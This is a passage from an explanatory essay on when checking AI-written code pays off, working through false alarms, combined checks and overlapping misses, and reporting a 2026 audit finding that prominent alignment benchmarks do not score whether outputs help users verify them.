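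The rule also works only if the person who does the check is the one who benefits from it. In a team, the author of a change saves time by generating it, a colleague spends time reviewing it, and customers may suffer if it fails. A developer whose employer counts accepted changes has little reason to spend 15 minutes preventing somebody else's loss.

### Two costs and benefits the rule leaves out

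The first is false alarms, which waste the user's time or good work. Suppose 90% of programs are correct, the reading produces a false alarm for one in ten of those, and each takes 20 minutes to dismiss. False alarms then add an average of 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8 minutes per program to the time the check takes.

The other is the later value of understanding. Someone who reads a program carefully may be able to change it faster next month or recognise the same mistake elsewhere. They would learn much less from seeing a run display the right answer. In the inequality, this benefit is added to the loss avoided. In the example with the smaller loss, reading would become worthwhile if it saved more than 5 minutes of later work on average. That is plausible for code the user will maintain but unlikely for a script they will soon delete. As the previous section explained, nobody has yet measured how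 large this benefit is over months of work.

### Combining two checks

A user who both runs and reads the program misses a fault only if both checks miss it. The run misses 70% of faults and the reading 50%. If the misses are independent, meaning that a fault the run misses is no harder than average for the reader to find, the chance that the program has a fault and neither check finds it is

$$0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.035.$$

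But if the reading finds every fault that the run finds, the run adds nothing, and the chance of an undetected fault stays at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. At the other extreme, the two checks find entirely different faults and together catch 80% of all faults, so the chance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

| How the checks overlap | Chance of an undetected fault | Average gain from both, if a fault costs 1,000 minutes |
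|---|---|---|
| The reading finds everything the run finds | 0.05 | 50 − 17 = 33 |
| Independent misses | 0.035 | 65 − 17 = 48 |
| No fault that both would find | 0.02 | 80 − 17 = 63 |

Reading alone gains 35 minutes, so in the first row the user would do slightly better to skip the run. A second check is therefore worthwhile only if catching the faults the first one missed saves more time than the check takes.

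In practice, two checks probably miss many of the same faults, because the same person usually does both. For instance, someone who has forgotten the rule about ties will miss the fault in the two-letter function both times. Repeating a similar check therefore helps little. It helps more to consult another source for the requirement, such as the original request or a colleague who knows what the program is for.

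### What benchmarks measure

AI companies compare their models on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. Most benchmarks estimate how often a model is right, which is the $p$ in the rule. An AI system could also help users by making errors easier to find or reducing the effort of checking, but a benchmark that scores only correctness wouldn't measure that improvement.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven benchmarks related to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. None scored whether an output helps the user verify it.

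The researchers chose the benchmarks for their influence and relevance to the argument, so this isn't a random sample. Five of the eleven mainly score individual answers or people's preferences between them. One of these five is TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods. Another benchmark uses tasks from real chat logs, and four cover longer interactions, such as following a company's policies while serving a customer. The eleventh, a control, tests AI systems that grade other systems' answers.

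Two trained coders who were not authors of the paper scored each benchmark separately on eight properties. Three of the properties come from the framework of Terry and colleagues, and the one called "verification support" covers understanding an output as well as checking it. The scale for it was:

- 0 if the benchmark scores only the quality of the answer
- 1 if it includes explanations or evidence but doesn't evaluate whether they help the user
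- 2 if it explicitly measures whether the system helps the user verify, criticise or understand the output

The coders had to support every score above 0 with a quotation from the benchmark's documentation. They agreed on 81 of the 88 scores, and both gave all eleven benchmarks a 0 for verification support. The researchers then added five well-known benchmarks to answer the objection that eleven were too few. These also scored 0. One coder had initially given HELM, a broad collection of tests, a 1 for its measures of explanations, but the coders settled on 0 because those measures serve researchers, not users.

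Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that their list of properties isn't neutral and that another research tradition would have produced a different one. The citation audits described earlier measured whether linked pages support an answer, which readers need in order to check it, and several experiments measured how well people catch errors with a particular aid. The benchmark audit therefore shows only that the prominent benchmarks it covered don't include this kind of measurement.

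The researchers also tested whether a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, can make answers easier to check. They used one to tell three models to state their assumptions and uncertainty and to suggest checks the user could make. On the same scale from 0 to 2, Claude Opus 4.7's average rose from 0.42 to 2.00 on requests that left out necessary details. GPT-4o, a much older model, stayed at 0.33 with every prompt they tried. The coders scored only the text of the answers and no users took part, so the study doesn't show whether the additions would have helped anyone catch an error or how long they would have taken to read.
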